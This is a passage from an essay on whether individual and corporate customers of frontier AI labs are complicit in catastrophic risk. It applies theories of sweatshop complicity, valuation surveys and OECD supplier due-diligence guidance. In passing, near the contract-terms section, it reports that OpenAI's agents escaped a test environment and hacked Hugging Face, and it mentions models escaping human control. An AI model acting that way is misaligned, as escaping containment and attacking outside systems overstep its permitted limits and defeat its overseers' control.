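Badness is the seriousness of the principal's wrong. If the labs are recklessly endangering billions of people, their wrong is about as serious as a wrong can be. If the risks they impose are justified, there is no wrong for the subscriber to be complicit in.

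A customer's responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily and whether she knows that she is contributing and that the company is acting wrongly. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame. Nobody forces a subscriber to use a chatbot for her e-mails, though an employer might come close. Lawford-Smith considers knowledge the weakest point in the case against people who buy sweatshop goods, because companies hide how they make their products. AI customers have less of an excuse, since the labs themselves have warned about catastrophic risk.

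A customer who fears frontier AI can more plausibly say she didn't know the labs were wrong to take the risk, because well-informed people disagree about it. She may also have reasoned that people who share her fears, and know far more than she does, still work at the lab. If they resign and say publicly that the lab is unsafe, she can no longer rely on that reasoning.

Contribution has six parts. The first is centrality, meaning how large and how necessary the contribution is, and the subscriber's is neither. She does better on planning, from an accuser's point of view, only if she has some say in what the lab does, and she has none. The other four are less clear:

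- **Proximity.** She pays the lab directly, with no shop in between. But many other people's decisions lie between her payment and any catastrophe, and Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as smaller when more choices and chances are still to come.
- **Reversibility.** She can cancel at any time, but she can't take back money that the lab has already spent on training a model.
- **Repetition.** She pays every month, usually without thinking about it.
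- **Responsiveness.** The lab responds to its subscribers as a body, and they respond to its new models, but it doesn't respond to her.

Lawford-Smith applies the same list to people who buy sweatshop clothes. She finds that their purchases are seldom central or planned in the relevant sense, but often repeated and usually irreversible, and concludes that shoppers are likely to score highly. Lepora and Goodin suggest taking a weighted average of the six parts, on a scale from 0 to 100. This can give a strangely high score to a very small contribution. If the subscriber, who pays $20 a month, scores zero for centrality and planning and 50 for each of the others, and all six count equally, her contribution scores about 33 out of 100.

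The formula gives a very different answer if contribution means only how much the payment adds to the wrong. Katz reads Lepora and Goodin this way, describing causal contribution as a discount on the badness of the wrong. Suppose the badness is 100, the subscriber is fully responsible and she shares none of the lab's purposes. Her blame is 33 if her contribution is 33%, but 0.00001 if it is one ten-millionth. The smaller figure is more plausible here, because a negligible contribution doesn't become large by being repeated every month.

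The last factor is shared purpose, and the subscriber shares little of the lab's purpose beyond wanting a useful product. This reduces her blame but doesn't remove it, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on her purposes. The enthusiast who wants his lab to win the race is also to blame under the second half, however little he pays.

Lawford-Smith has two further arguments against sweatshop shoppers. One is that a shopper who knows about an injustice and buys the product without a good reason may be condoning or deliberately overlooking it. Poverty could be a good reason, and so could devoting all one's efforts to another cause, such as climate change. This argument applies to a subscriber who knows about the risk and never objects to it. It is weaker against a subscriber who writes to her legislators about AI, because Lawford-Smith allows that a purchase may not signal acceptance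 if the buyer sanctions the company in other ways.

Her other argument is about probability. If each purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of helping to trigger a new order, a shopper can expect to have been complicit once after a hundred purchases. But if only one subscription in ten million triggers the training of a new model, as in the earlier illustration, a person who subscribes all her life will almost certainly never trigger one. So Lawford-Smith's strongest argument against people who buy T-shirts does little to show that AI subscribers are complicit, and the case against them has to rest on small contributions that change nothing.

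A small contribution gives a person only a weak reason to stop, which other considerations can outweigh. In one of Katz's examples, a mother on a low income wants a dress for her daughter's first day at school, and the ethical dress costs three times as much as the slave-made one. Katz suggests that she may not be wrong to buy the cheaper dress, but would be if both cost the same. The Prindle Institute (2022) likewise argues that complicity makes a purchase wrong only if the buyer has a reasonable alternative. Most people can write their own e-mails without AI, though it takes longer and the e-mails may be less tactful. Doing without AI is much harder for someone with dyslexia whose job depends on writing well.

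### The murderer's restaurant

Some people refuse to use chatbots without claiming that their refusal changes anything. In an online debate about this, a commenter compared using a chatbot to eating at a restaurant whose owner had killed your family and got away with it. Even if it were the best restaurant in town and your dinner would hurt nobody, you wouldn't eat there. The commenter admitted that the comparison wasn't perfect.

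One reply was that the AI companies had been reckless, whereas the restaurant owner had acted out of malice. The answer was that most people would also avoid the restaurant if the owner had killed the family through recklessness. That seems right. If the owner had killed a man's wife by driving drunk, the man wouldn't enjoy the food much more than if the owner had killed her on purpose.

A bigger difference is that the family in the story is already dead. A closer comparison is a restaurant owner who drives drunk past your children's school every afternoon and has so far hit nobody. Refusing to eat there still seems decent, but it would be strange to refuse and not ring the police. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* similarly argues that complicity arguments for veganism fail to account for the importance of reducing animal suffering.

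Still, the restaurant comparison captures something that the formula leaves out. *Philosophy Comes to Dinner*, a review of an essay collection on the ethics of eating, describes an activist who pickets the state capitol for farm animals and then eats a cheeseburger in a T-shirt that reads "Animals Are Our Friends". The reviewer thinks the activist's fault is a lack of integrity, because his lunch doesn't fit the hopes he has just marched for. Katz adds that people may be worse off in the long run if they live against their own commitments. Driver worries that a habit of small complicities could make someone more indifferent to large ones.

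Integrity can be a good reason to cancel a subscription, but only for someone who already thinks the lab is doing wrong. A subscriber who thinks the lab is careful isn't betraying her values, even if she is wrong about the lab. It can also be hard to say what integrity requires. A campaigner for AI regulation who drafts her leaflets with ChatGPT looks like an animal rights activist who eats a cheeseburger, but she could answer that, unlike him, she is using the product to advance her cause.

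### Risks that may come to nothing

Arguments about sweatshops and meat usually rely on victims who have already suffered. Driver notes that one way to explain what is wrong with Rebecca's purchase is that it dishonours the people the company exploited to make the blouse. Lawford-Smith compares buying a sweatshop T-shirt to saying nothing when a friend tells you about a racist remark he made on holiday. In both cases the injustice is over, and the fault is in overlooking it. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, has no victims yet and may never have any.

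The subscriber could still be complicit, because the labs are accused of endangering people, and they could be doing that now. In Katz's example, Bahani works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to Ryder, who talks as if he is about to go on a stabbing spree. Katz thinks the sale is disrespectful to the people Ryder might stab, even if he never uses the knife. As Lawford-Smith explains, Lepora and Goodin also judge a contribution by what the accomplice could have expected, regardless of luck. So a person can be complicit in endangering people even if the risk never materializes, though she then has no deaths to answer for.

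Not every contribution to a risk is wrong. Katz points out that lighting his gas oven creates a very small risk of killing someone, and it isn't clear that this is wrong. One subscription may add no more risk than that. But the total risk from gas ovens is small, and the neighbours who impose it on one another all benefit from using them, whereas the labs' own leaders say that AI could be catastrophic. Paying an AI company may be more like paying a gas supplier that knows its pipes are leaking. Most of its customers would probably keep their heating on without feeling very guilty, though a neighbour might fairly ask why they had never complained.

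AI customers are also among the people at risk, unlike most people who buy sweatshop clothes. This makes it harder to accuse them of disregarding the victims, which is a large part of Katz's case against shoppers. A mother who pays a company that may endanger her own children is unlikely to be indifferent to their lives. She probably doubts the danger, or doubts that her payment matters, and if she is wrong, her fault is more like carelessness than contempt.

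It is also hard to see when anyone could hold her to account. Katz imagines one of Ryder's victims meeting Bahani after the stabbings and Bahani having to explain himself. If the AI catastrophe never happens, there will be no victim to meet, and everyone's survival won't show whether the risk was serious. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to demand an explanation. So her complicity is useful mainly as a reason to act beforehand.

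### Responsibility without blame

Brock points out in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* that whether people are complicit, whether they are to blame for it and what they should do about it are separate questions. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young tried to answer the third without blaming consumers. Under her social connection model, people who take part in the social processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to change those processes, even if they have done nothing wrong themselves.

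Young's main example was the clothing industry. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), the anti-sweatshop movement inspired her because its supporters felt responsible for distant garment workers even though buying clothes wasn't morally wrong. She called this responsibility political, as opposed to moral or legal, and thought people should meet it by acting together. Lawford-Smith's *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* describes a related idea, "task responsibility", which falls on whoever is best placed to deal with a harm, whether or not they are to blame.

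Young's model fits the race between the labs quite well, because everyone in it, including the customers who switch to the best AI model, could be acting for ordinary reasons while the danger grows. It fits the decisions of a lab's executives less well. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* credits her with showing how institutions can cause severe hardship that is hard to trace to intentional wrongdoing by individuals. The decision to train an AI model that might be dangerous is easier to trace. But someone can blame the executives for that decision and still think customers should help change the conditions in which executives make it.

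On Young's view, cancelling wouldn't be enough by itself. The subscriber should join others in pressing for safer AI, perhaps by supporting regulation or by complaining to the lab along with other customers. Someone who has never paid for a chatbot may also be connected to the labs, through a pension fund that owns their shares or an employer that buys their services. So on Young's model, it matters little whether someone pays $20 a month. A customer who keeps her subscription and campaigns for slower AI development could be doing more of what Young asks than one who cancels and does nothing else.

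## The view that paying is permissible, or better than refusing

Some philosophers and economists who write about sweatshops would go further than Young and say that the customer has nothing to make up for. They think buying cheap clothes helps the workers who sew them, and that boycotts hurt those workers. If the same is true of AI, the customers who cancel could be the ones who need to justify their choice.

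### The defence of sweatshops

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, points out that most people who work in sweatshops choose to. Their other options may be terrible, but the choice is strong evidence that they prefer the factory to those options, so anyone who takes the factory away will probably harm them. It may also violate their autonomy, because they work there to survive or to keep their children in school, and few choices matter more to a person. Zwolinski argues that, other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy, and therefore wrong to support a ban or boycott that would close the factory.

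Zwolinski doesn't claim that the owner treats the workers well, or even permissibly. In one of his examples, a kidnapper asks his prisoner which of two meals she would like. Her answer doesn't excuse the kidnapping, but the kidnapper wrongs her again if he gives her the other meal. Outsiders can also wrong a worker by overriding her choice, even if poverty left her few options. Zwolinski does allow outsiders to talk her out of taking the job, or to open a better factory and compete for her labour. He also accepts that a strong enough reason could justify taking the job away.

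In *Sweatshop Regulation*, the economist Powell (2016) offers evidence from Indonesia, where the real minimum wage more than doubled between 1989 and 1996. On his reading of a study by Harrison and Scorse, employment in footwear and clothing fell by 35%. Unskilled wages rose by 0.675% for every 1% rise in the minimum, so a doubling would raise the pay of workers who kept their jobs by about 67.5%. If 100 workers had each earned $1 a day, the 65 who remained would earn about $109 a day between them. Powell adds that the 35 who lost their jobs would compete with other poor people for worse jobs and push down pay in those jobs.

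Powell was answering Coakley and Kates, who think regulation could make the world's poorest workers better off overall. They argue that wages are a small part of the price of a shoe, so higher wages would barely raise the price and would reduce sales only slightly. Powell replies that a factory owner can cut jobs without losing sales, by buying machines or moving production to another country. Both sides agree that the gains of workers who keep their jobs have to be weighed against the losses of those who don't. Coakley and Kates think it absurd to refuse an enormous raise for 99 workers because the hundredth would be laid off.

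The Indonesian figures are about a law that raised pay. A boycott reduces sales without raising anyone's pay, unless the factory raises wages to end it.

### Whether a trade that helps both sides can be wrong

Defenders of sweatshops often rely on the nonworseness claim. According to this claim, a voluntary trade that benefits both sides and harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no trade, provided that neither side had a duty to trade. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the claim but rejected it, as Faraci (2019) points out in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*.

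*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates 2022) illustrates the claim's appeal with two electronics companies. Everyone condemns Apple for making its products in Chinese sweatshops and praises Mapple for making its products in automated factories in California. But Mapple does nothing for poor people in China, whereas Apple gives some of them a better job than they had. If Mapple isn't doing anything wrong, it is hard to see how Apple can be.

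Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, answers that an employer acquires a duty to pay the people who depend on him a wage that meets their basic needs. He needn't impoverish himself to do so, and if competition makes a full living wage impractical, progress towards one can be enough. An employer who profits from workers while ignoring needs he has a duty to meet is exploiting them, even if they are glad of the job. Zwolinski replies to stricter versions of this view that if a company owes a high wage to everyone it hires but nothing to people it doesn't hire, it can avoid all blame by hiring nobody, which leaves the workers worse off.

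Kates thinks defenders of sweatshops are wrong about who owns the profits. If someone bakes a cake alone and gives his neighbour a slice, she can't complain that the slice is small. But if he supplies the oven and she does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them, and he can't decide alone how much she gets, even though he could have asked a different neighbour to bake it. Sweatshop owners and workers likewise produce the profits together. Kates concludes that Apple was free to stay out of China, but once it is there it owes its workers a fair share.

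These replies are about what employers owe, and a shopper isn't the employer. Faraci argues that an employer can wrong his workers by underpaying them, but that outsiders should still do nothing that would lead to the workers losing their jobs. This is a sensible position, and it means Zwolinski could be right about boycotts even if Snyder and Kates are right about wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers think a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair.

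### Why the defence fits AI badly

Snyder describes Wang Chenghua, who worked in a Chinese box factory, putting metal strips under a mechanical hammer once a second until he lost several fingers. He took the risk and got the wages, however low. When someone buys an AI subscription, she gets help with her e-mails and the lab gets $20, but the catastrophic risk falls on everyone alive.

The sale is voluntary and benefits both sides, but the nonworseness claim also requires that it harm nobody else. Kates grants for the sake of argument that sweatshop trades meet this condition, but notes that Malmqvist, another critic, thinks voluntary trades often fail it. A sale that helps to fund a dangerous AI model would fail it more clearly than a sale of trainers, unless the danger is negligible or the people exposed to it gain more than they lose.

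Zwolinski limits his defence to choices that don't violate other people's rights. A believer whose religion orders him to kill a non-believer can't demand that others respect his choice to obey. The sweatshop worker is different because only her own rights are at stake, and autonomy includes being able to waive them. An AI subscriber can't waive a stranger's right not to be endangered.

The argument that boycotts hurt the vulnerable is also weaker for AI. If a boycott shrank a frontier lab, most of the people laid off would be engineers with good prospects. People in poorer countries who label data for AI companies are closer to sweatshop workers, so Zwolinski's argument would apply to them almost unchanged. But few people deciding whether to cancel ChatGPT are worried about putting data labellers out of work.

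Even a customer's own choice can be weak evidence that she has gained. Zwolinski considers whether sweatshops close off other options, for example by crushing unions or driving local firms out of business. If they do, a worker's choice shows only that the sweatshop is the best option left. A translator may be in the same position if she subscribes because her clients now expect the speed and prices that AI makes possible. She would rather have the subscription than not, but she might have preferred a world in which nobody had one.

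### Gains for people who never bought anything

The best reply to this is that the rest of the world gains too. AI may help scientists cure diseases, as Amodei hopes, and may make tutoring or legal advice available to people who could never afford them. If the average person can expect to gain more from AI than she loses from the risk, the sale doesn't harm third parties on balance. People already accept the danger that lorries pose to pedestrians who aren't their customers, because lorries also bring food to the shops.

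This reply is stronger against people who want no advanced AI at all than against people who want it built more slowly. If the labs took two more years, most of the cures would presumably still arrive, just later. The delay would matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. A man of seventy with cancer may have good reason to want the labs to hurry. His healthy granddaughter will probably have the same drugs by the time she needs them, even if the labs slow down, and she has more years to lose in a catastrophe.

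A person can also benefit from something without consenting to it. Zwolinski says he couldn't justifiably force a neighbour to give up a religion, even if the neighbour would be better off without it. By the same principle, a lab couldn't justify endangering a woman who wants no part in its project just by showing that she will probably benefit from it.

However, nobody could drive a lorry or run a power station if every stranger put at risk had to agree first. Societies usually let a legislature decide which risks are worth taking, whereas the labs have mostly decided for themselves. Until that changes, the possible cures are a reason to think that paying might do good, but they don't settle whether the lab may risk other people's lives to get them.

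### What chatbots are worth to their users

The gains to users are easier to measure. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. They made each person one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need. The study included 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

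| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean compensation for a month without AI tools | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| American adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value to users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and twelve months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare it with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025, and conclude that most of the value goes to users and little to the companies. Their revenue figure leaves out business customers, so it understates what the companies earn.

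The questions were hypothetical, so people might not stick to the prices they named if offered real money. One part of the paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, which would make the rise look steeper. However, 12% of people refused even $500, and the economists capped everyone's value at that amount, which may have made some values too low.

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. Counted at $500 each, the people who refused the top offer account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. Regular use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, adding about $37 to the median. But half of all users would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40, a little over half the price of ChatGPT Plus.

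The argument that AI is too useful to give up is strong for some customers but weak for most. A programmer who would refuse $500 to give it up has a serious reason to keep using it, but someone who would accept $12 can hardly say that quitting is too great a sacrifice. The total benefit of $172 billion a year may still matter, but it can consist of a few large benefits and many small ones, and each customer can justify paying only by her own.

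Even these figures overstate what most people would lose by cancelling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up all AI tools, including the free ones, but a subscriber who cancels can go back to the free version. Three-quarters of respondents had no paid plan. Among otherwise similar respondents, those with a paid plan valued a month's access only about $2.90 more than those without one. This difference doesn't show what a paid plan is worth, nor does it support the idea that subscribers would suffer badly without one.

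The economists left out harms to other people, so their total can't show that the benefits of AI exceed the risks. In the illustration of the ten million subscribers, one subscription had an expected harm of 0.0008 deaths. At $10 million per life, that harm comes to $8,000, more than five times what the average user gains from a year of chatbots ($1,494) and nearly 60 times what the median user gains ($137). But if the additional model raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred million instead of one in a million, the harm would come to $80, less than even the median user's gain. Nobody can measure the risk from a future model precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

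### Choosing the most careful lab

A customer who accepts that the risk is serious but still wants a chatbot may think it best to pay the lab that takes the risk most seriously. Some people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude have reasoned this way. Such customers hope that the careful lab will take business from careless ones and hire the best researchers. Rivals may also copy its precautions once they see that caution attracts customers. Zwolinski would not object, since he thinks a good way to fight a sweatshop is to compete with it.

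Most customers would lose little by switching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how highly users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools, which fits the weak brand loyalty that Egan and colleagues found. If two products are about equally good, even a small difference in safety is a reason to prefer the safer one.

Customers may struggle to tell which lab is careful and whether it will stay careful. The usual candidate is Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it changed the pledge so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Someone who subscribed in January because of the original pledge was, by March, paying a company that had changed it.

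Anthropic's willingness to slow down also depends on its rivals, although thezvi expects it to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. He says its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Many people who worry about AI consider closing the loop the most dangerous thing a lab could do. Customers who pay Anthropic because it is careful are therefore also helping to fund that plan.

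In Anthropic's favor, a lab that stopped alone might lose its influence, and a promise to slow down together is better than no promise. thezvi thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety, perhaps because shareholders were going to read it. But a customer cannot enforce that willingness. According to thezvi, the founders will largely control the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to oversee it.

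A careful lab can also speed up the race. Suppose two labs are competing to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one wins and 10% if the careless one does. The careful lab has a 30% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 8.5%. If customers switch to it and raise its chance to 40%, the overall risk falls to 8%. But the careless lab may cut corners to keep up with a stronger rival, and the careful lab may do the same. If this raises the risk from each by a tenth, to 5.5% and 11%, the overall risk becomes 8.8%, higher than before anyone switched.

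The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two conditions the argument depends on. One lab must be safer than another, and the benefit of helping it win must be larger than the harm of intensifying the competition. No customer can know whether the second condition holds. Some of the safer lab's customers would otherwise buy from no lab. Their spending doesn't reduce a rival's revenue, so it is more likely to speed up the race than spending by customers who switch from a rival.

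Ciriello objected in Independent Australia in March 2026 that switching suppliers doesn't make a customer blameless, because every large supplier has comparable entanglements. This is a good answer to someone who thinks switching ends her complicity, but a weaker one to someone who wants to do less harm. Companies can be compromised in similar ways and still differ in how they test a dangerous model before releasing it. If they don't differ, or customers can't detect the difference, she may as well choose by price.

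Choosing the least bad supplier also makes the most sense for people who need a supplier. Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops is powerful because a worker's other options may be theft or starvation. An AI customer usually has better options, such as using a smaller company's tool that runs on a free model, or writing the e-mail herself. So the argument for the careful lab gives her a reason to choose it over its rivals, but a much weaker reason to buy from a frontier lab at all.

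### People who work on AI risk

The case for paying is strongest for those who use AI to make AI safer. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, a worried user wrote on an online forum that anyone who shared their fears should cancel ChatGPT. A commenter replied that ChatGPT made their whole team much more productive, and that the money from a few subscriptions was very unlikely to speed up AI. If the team's work reduces the risk from AI even slightly, the subscription could do more good than harm. The good comes from using the product, so this differs from offsetting the harm with a separate donation.

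The original writer compared this to an animal activist who eats factory-farmed meat to save time for helping animals. Most people would think the activist was making excuses, since beans are also quick to cook. Someone who studies whether AI models deceive their users is more like an inspector who has to visit a farm, because she can't do her work without using the models. A person who uses ChatGPT to tidy up reports about AI policy falls somewhere in between.

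For the policy writer, the argument depends on how much time she saves and what she does with it. Suppose a $20 subscription saves her two hours a month. The argument works if two hours of her work reduce the risk by more than $20 of revenue increases it. This may well be true because the labs have so much money that another $20 changes little, while a small charity may have only three people who can write a good briefing. It is less obvious that she saves two hours. In the American survey, people who used AI at work valued it only about $9 a month more than similar people who didn't, though a charity worker's valuation wouldn't include the benefit of her work to everyone else.

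The argument justifies using AI only for work that reduces risk, not for things like planning a holiday, and it justifies only the cheapest plan that is adequate for that work. If her drafts are just as good without AI, she has no more justification for paying than anyone else.

Almost anybody can also make this argument. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can say her work matters more than the small help she gives the lab, and so can a colleague making the next model more powerful, if he believes his employer is the careful one. People tend to overestimate the importance of their own work, especially when going without the tool would mean doing more of it by hand. A useful check is whether the researcher would pay the same $20 to a company she disliked for the same increase in output. If she would, the tool is probably worth the money to her cause. If she wouldn't, she may be paying because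 she likes the company or enjoys the product, which has little to do with reducing the risk.

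## What corporate customers owe

A charity that pays $20 a month can fairly say that its money hardly matters to a frontier lab. Larger buyers can't say so as easily, and they supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Five customers accounted for about 25% of it in the nine months to September 2026, although none supplied more than 10%, according to the Financial Express (2026). Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in those nine months, so the top five paid about $8.3 billion, or nearly $1.7 billion each on average. Over the year to September, about 250 customers paid at least $10 million each, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 at least $100,000.

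### When one buyer is bigger than the buffer

Budolfson's T-shirt printer prints more once his sales pass 18,000. One more customer almost certainly won't take him past that number, but a school that orders 5,000 shirts will, whatever his other customers do. The inefficacy objection therefore works only for buyers whose orders are small compared with the seller's slack.

In the earlier illustration, a lab trains one more model for every ten million subscribers. A firm that spends $10 million a year pays as much as about 42,000 people on $20-a-month plans. On those invented figures, it has roughly a 1 in 240 chance of causing the lab to train another model, and its expected harm is 33 deaths. On average, each of Anthropic's top five customers pays as much as nine million subscribers, which is nearly enough to lead to another model by itself.

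Ten million dollars is about one dollar in every 3,500 that Anthropic earned over the year to September, or what it took in every 78 minutes of the third quarter. A customer spending that much can't expect to change the lab's plans by leaving. It is more plausible that one of the five largest customers could, and Anthropic warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending, which might hurt its results.

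A firm's contribution can also grow without anyone deciding that it should, if staff find more uses for the tool. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much on average, after allowing for those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### A firm that pays $10 million a year

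Such a firm is in a worse position than the subscriber on most of the factors that Lepora and Goodin use to judge an accomplice. It can hardly plead ignorance. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that the warning about existential risk is in a 335-page public filing. A subscriber can be forgiven for not reading it, but a firm about to spend $10 million can pay somebody to. Its lawyers may still conclude that the lab is taking a justified risk, but they are less likely to have asked whether it is, because a company checking a supplier usually wants to know whether its own data will be safe.

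The firm's payment is much less trivial than $20, though still far from central to what the lab does. How much that difference matters depends on how one reads Lepora and Goodin. If the six parts of contribution are averaged, the subscriber scored about 33 out of 100, and a firm might score 45, with 10 for centrality, 30 for planning, 80 for responsiveness and 50 for each of the other three. That gap is strangely small, given that the firm pays 42,000 times as much. On Katz's reading, blame shrinks in proportion to the contribution, so the firm's blame is 42,000 times the subscriber's, which seems closer to the truth.

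The firm has alternatives that most individuals lack. It can run a free model on its own computers, pay a smaller supplier or hire more people. It may answer that it would lose business without the best models because its competitors use them. The labs make much the same argument about one another, and a firm that rejects it from a lab should be wary of relying on it.

The biggest difference between a firm and an individual subscriber is that the firm can bargain. A subscriber accepts the standard terms or goes without, but a customer spending $10 million can usually get a meeting with the developer. Lawford-Smith's idea of task responsibility therefore applies better to the firm than to the subscriber.

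### The standard written for companies

Companies already have an official standard for dealing with suppliers who do harm. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has turned similar ideas into detailed advice. Both are voluntary. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the OECD published a version for AI on February 19, 2026. This guidance covers companies that only use AI as well as those that build it.

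The standard separates three ways in which a company can be involved in a harm. The OECD illustrates each with an invented company:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | A developer trains a model on its users' private data, and the model leaks it | Stop, and repair the harm |
| Contributing | A seller supplies staff-surveillance software, without safeguards, to a firm with a record of union-busting | Stop its own part, help repair the harm and press the other firm to change |
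| Directly linked | A developer buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures | Press the supplier to change |

A firm that buys AI from a reckless lab most resembles the developer that buys the images. The developer didn't cause the harm, but its product depends on a supplier that did. According to the OECD, if the developer keeps buying and does nothing about the workers, its link to the harm may become a contribution over time. So a customer's position depends partly on what it does after it learns of the harm, which the formula for complicity largely leaves out.

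A contribution must also be substantial, and the OECD excludes minor or trivial ones. One dollar in 3,500 is probably minor, but one dollar in twenty, the average for each of Anthropic's top five customers, is much harder to dismiss.

The standard doesn't fit the complaint against AI customers well, because it traces harm through a firm's products and the complaint is about money. Suppose a firm uses this year's model, and its payments help the lab train next year's, which is dangerous. If the firm never uses the new model, the danger has no connection to its products, so the firm isn't directly linked to it. The firm could only be contributing to the danger, and then its share has to be substantial. Most firms can't rely on this argument, though, because they will upgrade to the new model.

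Under the commentary on Guiding Principle 19, a company that has leverage over a supplier, meaning the ability to change its conduct, should use it, and a company that lacks leverage should try to get some. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after thinking about whom its departure would hurt. A company that can't do without the supplier may stay longer, but it should be able to show that it is still trying to change the supplier's conduct, and it should accept any damage to its own reputation. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company should expect to see change.

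The same principle suggests a short deadline for frontier AI labs. Customers who left a lab would hurt fewer vulnerable people than customers who left a sweatshop, and the harm AI could cause is about as severe as a harm can be.

### Whether the standard reaches catastrophic risk

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is the main UN document applying the Guiding Principles to businesses and governments that buy AI without developing it. It deals mostly with "narrow AI", such as software that screens job applicants, and its examples concern discrimination, privacy and worker monitoring. It doesn't directly cover how labs develop their models, though the Working Group notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage.

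The OECD comes closer. Its list of high-risk uses covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including AI that makes them easier to design or acquire. It suggests that a developer who isn't confident of training a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first. It also wants developers to stop work when severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. But the list leaves out loss of human control. A list of uses is a poor way to cover that danger anyway, because a model that escapes its developers' control may do harm that no user asked for.

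A buyer could still consider catastrophic risk under the general rules. The OECD tells companies to deal first with the most likely and most severe harms, and it measures severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Human extinction is the worst case on all three measures, so a firm that gives it even a small probability should put it near the top of its list. In practice, a compliance team will probably start with hiring software because it has already led to lawsuits.

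### What a buyer can ask for

The OECD suggests asking suppliers that look risky which safety standards they have committed to, what serious risks they have found and how they prioritize them. Buyers should also ask what these suppliers have done about those risks, with dates where possible, how they check the results and whether they help people who have been harmed. If a supplier won't answer, the buyer can turn to academic studies or safety ratings, and keep asking.

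Some buyers have gone further and written contract terms for AI. The UN Working Group describes standard AI clauses that the EU proposed for public authorities in 2023, which include language on protecting human rights. Chile's standard tender asks suppliers for measures of statistical fairness, extra data protection and tests for bias. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) advises firms to insist on "meaningful exit rights" and the ability to take their prompts and workflows with them. These terms protect the buyer, or the people its software makes decisions about, from the system being sold, but none of them concerns catastrophic risk.

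Terms aimed at catastrophic risk wouldn't be hard to draft. A buyer could require outside experts to test each new model before the buyer gets access, and ask to see the results. Amodei has promised in an essay to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but a customer could sue over that promise only if it were in a contract. A contract term would have given some protection to customers who relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company later changed.

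A buyer could also ask for prompt notice when a model escapes a test environment. Ordinary breach clauses cover the customer's own data, so they probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell its other customers that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The contract could also let the buyer cancel its minimum spend without penalty if the lab weakened its published safety policy. And a firm that is happy with its current model could ask the lab to keep that model running for several more years. This would show demand for an existing product and weaken the lab's argument that customers force it to release more capable models.

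Many of Anthropic's customers can already leave at any time because they pay by usage and have no long contract, as Muppidi and Hirsch report. But this also leaves them with no agreement in which to put the other conditions. The labs are pressing customers to sign for several years to make revenue more predictable, and a lab is probably most willing to accept awkward terms when it wants a signature. A multi-year commitment also helps the lab plan and raise money, so the customer would be contributing more in exchange for more influence. That is worthwhile only if the customer can enforce the conditions.

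Firms can also ask a developer for changes together. The UN Working Group thinks a single buyer may lack the influence to change a developer's practices, but a group could have it. It mentions the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 member companies share guidelines on AI ethics. Five buyers who supply a quarter of a lab's revenue would have far more influence than 250 companies that share guidelines. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed its top five customers, so campaigners, and even those customers' own shareholders, may not know whom to press.

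So far, business customers seem to be pressing labs mainly on price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes business revenue as Anthropic's greatest strength and a possible weak point if companies rebel against the cost. A lab that would cut its prices to keep a customer might also agree to an outside test, but it is unlikely to offer one unless the customer asks.

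### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The best-known attempt by a customer to change a lab's terms in 2026 came in February, when the US Department of Defense tried to get Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for domestic spying or for final decisions about whether to kill someone, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. President Trump then ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left" and "woke".

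Shortly afterwards, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use ChatGPT on its classified network. He said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Many critics suspected that OpenAI had given the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

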